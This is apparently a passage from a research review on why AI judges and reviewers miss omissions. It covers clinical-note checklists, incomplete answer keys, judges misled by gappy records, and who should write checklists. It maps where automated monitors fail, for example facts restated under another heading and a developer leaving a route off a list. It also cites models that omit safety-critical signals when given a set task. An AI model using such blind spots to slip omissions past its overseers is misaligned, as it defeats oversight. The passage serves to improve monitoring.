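Fox and colleagues also tested which part of the method matters, on 131 omissions that the optimiser had never seen:

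| Judge | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| The same, with the list of facts in its instructions | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| A list of facts and a separate verdict on each | 0.786 |

About a third of the improvement comes from giving the judge the list, and the rest comes from having it give a separate verdict on each item. A judge that gives only one overall score can be given the list and still never give a verdict on the allergy.

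The verdicts on individual facts also have to stay separate, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes whose share of listed facts fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

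The test may favour the pipeline, because Fox and colleagues also built the test notes by listing and checking facts. They reply that a cruder method with entirely different prompts ranked the notes about equally well. They also selected ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and Fox, a physician, sided with the pipeline on all ten without knowing which judgment came from which judge. An outside clinician's opinion would be stronger evidence.

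On real notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of notes that an earlier review had cleared. Some of the flags on cleared notes may be real omissions that the review missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the cleared notes. An overseer who applies a benchmark's threshold to real documents could therefore get far more false alarms than expected.

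### A fact that survives under another heading

Both methods almost always missed the removal of a fact from one part of a note when another part still stated it. Suppose a note's allergy section no longer mentions clindamycin, but the treatment plan says to avoid it because of an allergy. The judge finds the allergy in the plan and doesn't flag the omission, but a nurse who reads only the allergy section isn't warned. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

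The judge is arguably right when the note still states the fact somewhere. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of 61 such cases the statement was under a different heading, so only someone who read the whole note would find it. They suggest checking each section separately, but haven't tested this. The problem seems to lie in the question. The answer to "Does the note mention the allergy?" can be yes even when the allergy section doesn't list it, because the question covers the whole note.

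### Missing members of an answer key

Checklists raise the question of whether AI models can write complete ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write answer keys and tests for other AI systems. An answer key can contain a wrong answer or lack a right one. They argue that missing answers are much harder for a reviewer to catch, and they make this argument precise in Observation 2.

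Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, can always tell whether an answer they name belongs in the key, but can't ask enough questions to check every answer outside it. They also don't know how many correct answers exist, and have no *coverage certificate*, meaning evidence that a list or search covered the whole domain. The reviewer can expose any wrong answer in the key with one question, because it is written down. But they can't certify that no right answer is missing, because two sets of right answers can agree on everything the reviewer asks about and differ elsewhere. This is the two-worlds argument applied to lists. The reviewer may still happen to think of a missing answer, and knowing the total would reveal that something is missing, but not what.

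To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues took 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. They either added two wrong words to a list or removed two right ones, then asked models to correct it.

| Reviewer | Added words caught | Removed words restored | Words wrongly removed from a correct list | Words wrongly added to a correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
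| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added an average of more than five words to each list that was already correct. Some of these additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. Still, a reviewer that proposes so many additions will sometimes name a missing item by chance.

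A test on simpler lists avoids the problem of disputed synonyms. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. It caught planted wrong words 94.3% of the time, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the correct lists. It caught missing words 63.6% of the time and proposed additions to 54.4% of the correct lists. Subtracting false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Observation 2 can't explain this failure, because GPT-5.1 had the rule and all 15 words and could have checked each one.

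If reviewers mostly remove wrong answers and seldom restore missing ones, repeated review makes an answer key too narrow. Chen and colleagues also examined 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, where the answer keys omitted correct answers ten times as often as they included wrong ones. AI models identified these errors, so the ratio is less reliable than the results with planted errors.

### Writing a rule instead of a list

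The same 15-word lists show that a model can know a rule perfectly and still fail to list what fits it. Chen and colleagues asked models to do three things: judge each word separately, list all the words that fit, or write a short program that applies the rule. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Judge each word | List the words that fit | Write the rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
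| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |

To write the program, the model only has to translate one sentence from the instructions, and the computer then applies it to every word. To write the list, the model has to decide about all 15 words and when to stop in a single pass, and nothing makes it go back to a word it skipped. A form with a checkbox for every word helps because the model can no longer skip one or stop early. In a separate run, the form raised the 14B model's score from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below its score when it judged each word separately.

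Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap on these lists. GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.673 to 0.976 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.881 to 0.964, probably because the models could go through the words one at a time.

The advantage of writing a rule disappears when the model has to work out the rule itself. Chen and colleagues gave models a description in words and asked them to write tests that decide whether a program is correct. The Qwen models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, although the same models were good at judging individual programs. The tests usually ran properly but expected the wrong output. Reasoning greatly improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests but didn't improve GPT-5.1's.

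Using an example already known to be correct worked better. Chen and colleagues ran each set of tests on a correct program and discarded the set if it rejected the program. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most 5% of the correct programs they then tried, compared with 58% to 92% before. Only 5% to 39% of the sets passed this check, but many of the others could be made usable by replacing each wrong expected output with what the correct program returned. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the usable share from 21% to 69%. The rejection rates were somewhat higher for programs written by other families of models.

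An overseer can test a checklist the same way, by looking for one item they know belongs on it. If the item is missing, the list is incomplete. Finding it is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because it is only one example. An overseer who can state a rule for what belongs on the list should have a program apply it. For example, having a program find every address a server answers is a better way to find its routes than asking a model to list the ones it can think of.

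### Records with gaps

A judge may also have an incomplete record that looks complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges to check answers that cited internet standards. Newer documents had replaced some of the cited ones. The judges saw the title, date and summary of the old and new documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues had removed half the replacements from that record.

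The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught when the relevant replacement was missing from the record:

| Judge | Documents only | Record lists the old document as "in force" | Record lists "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
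| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"No replacement recorded" is true of the damaged record. Although the judges had evidence of a replacement, they mostly took the lack of a recorded one to mean that there was none.

With the warning, every judge except Gemma regained most of the catches it had lost, but false alarms returned too. Of 48 documents that a newer one had only updated, GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly reported none as replaced when they had the record and no warning. With the warning, they wrongly reported eight and six, the same numbers as when they had no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges had probably gone back to ignoring the record instead of weighing it better. With the correct record, the judges caught nearly everything, but so would a program that simply looked up each document. A general warning doesn't identify which entries to doubt. Stating which years or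 types of document the record covers in full would be more useful.

### Why judges miss omissions

Weak attention to gaps, the lack of anything to point at, and missing information about coverage could each explain some of these failures.

The attention mechanism may make omissions harder to notice, but it can't make noticing them impossible. GPT-5.1 still uses attention when it reasons, and with reasoning it listed nearly all the right words. In AbsenceBench, the best result on code changes was only 64.9% even with markers at every gap, so the models had other difficulties as well.

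Fox and colleagues' own explanation, that "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check, fits their results better. It explains why changing the wording failed and why a list with separate verdicts worked. It also fits the case of the fact stated twice, where the judge has something to point to but picks the wrong statement.

If that were the whole explanation, people should have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. But the task was different, and the physicians may have used their own idea of what a good reply contains as a checklist. Evidence from code review points the other way, since reviewers in a study by Braz and colleagues found a familiar-looking injection flaw much more often than a missing limit. It seems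 too early to say that only machines have this weakness.

Missing information about coverage can't explain the results on clinical notes or deleted lines, because those judges had the whole source. But it limits every judge that doesn't have the whole source, and a better model couldn't overcome this limit, though it might overcome the other two problems.

### Who writes the checklist

An AI judge can be quite reliable at noticing omissions once it has a fixed list of what an answer should contain. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) compared English and Bengali answers to 157 everyday tasks. Before any model answered, Roy listed each task's *required information units*, the separate things a good answer had to contain, and independent reviewers checked the lists. An AI judge then scored the answers unit by unit. A person who rated 81 of the most important units without seeing the judge's scores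 agreed with the judge on 79 of them about whether the unit had been omitted. Only one person did this check, and the sample was chosen partly using the judge's own ratings, so the agreement may be lower elsewhere.

Roy's results also show that an answer can address a point and still get it wrong. The models omitted at most 3% of the important units in either language, so counting omissions would have revealed almost no difference between the languages. But the two smaller models' answers were more often wrong or inadequate in Bengali. One task asked what to do when files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. A good answer had to say to leave the affected files alone as evidence. One Bengali answer discussed the files but advised removing the virus and restoring the system to an earlier date.

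An item missing from the checklist is missed again by everyone who uses it. If the list includes a required item with probability c, and the judge notices its absence with probability d, then

P(the omission is caught) = c × d

For ABSENTIA's route list, c was 27/30, or 90%. A checklist may also make a judge less likely to mention other things. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a set task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It attributes these omissions to what the models were asked to report rather than to limited attention. An overseer could therefore also ask an open question in a separate request.

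In Fox and colleagues' tests, the model that listed facts from transcripts recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed for the same scripted consultations. This figure excludes three of the 30 lists, which the critics had rejected. On recordings of people talking, the first version of the instructions produced lists with serious problems for 19 of 57 consultations. Some lists presented garbled speech as confident fact, and others included small talk. Revised instructions reduced the number of lists with serious problems to four.

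Someone also has to decide which omissions matter. Extending the pipeline's rule to cover supporting facts as well as critical ones would have caught 59.0% of omissions, but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes. Two leading AI models that graded the importance of facts without guidance agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Two models with a written standard agreed much more, so the standard has a large effect on what the judge reports.

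The party under review shouldn't write the list alone, since a developer could leave route 143 off it. Someone who has already read the answer may also list mainly what it contains, so it is better to fix the list before any answer exists, as Roy does, or to hide the note from the model that writes the list, as Fox and colleagues do. An opponent can also add items. A security engineer who knows about route 143 only has to put it on the list, and the judge then has one more route to check. Additions need a limit, since an opponent who wants to delay the release could add hundreds of trivial ones.
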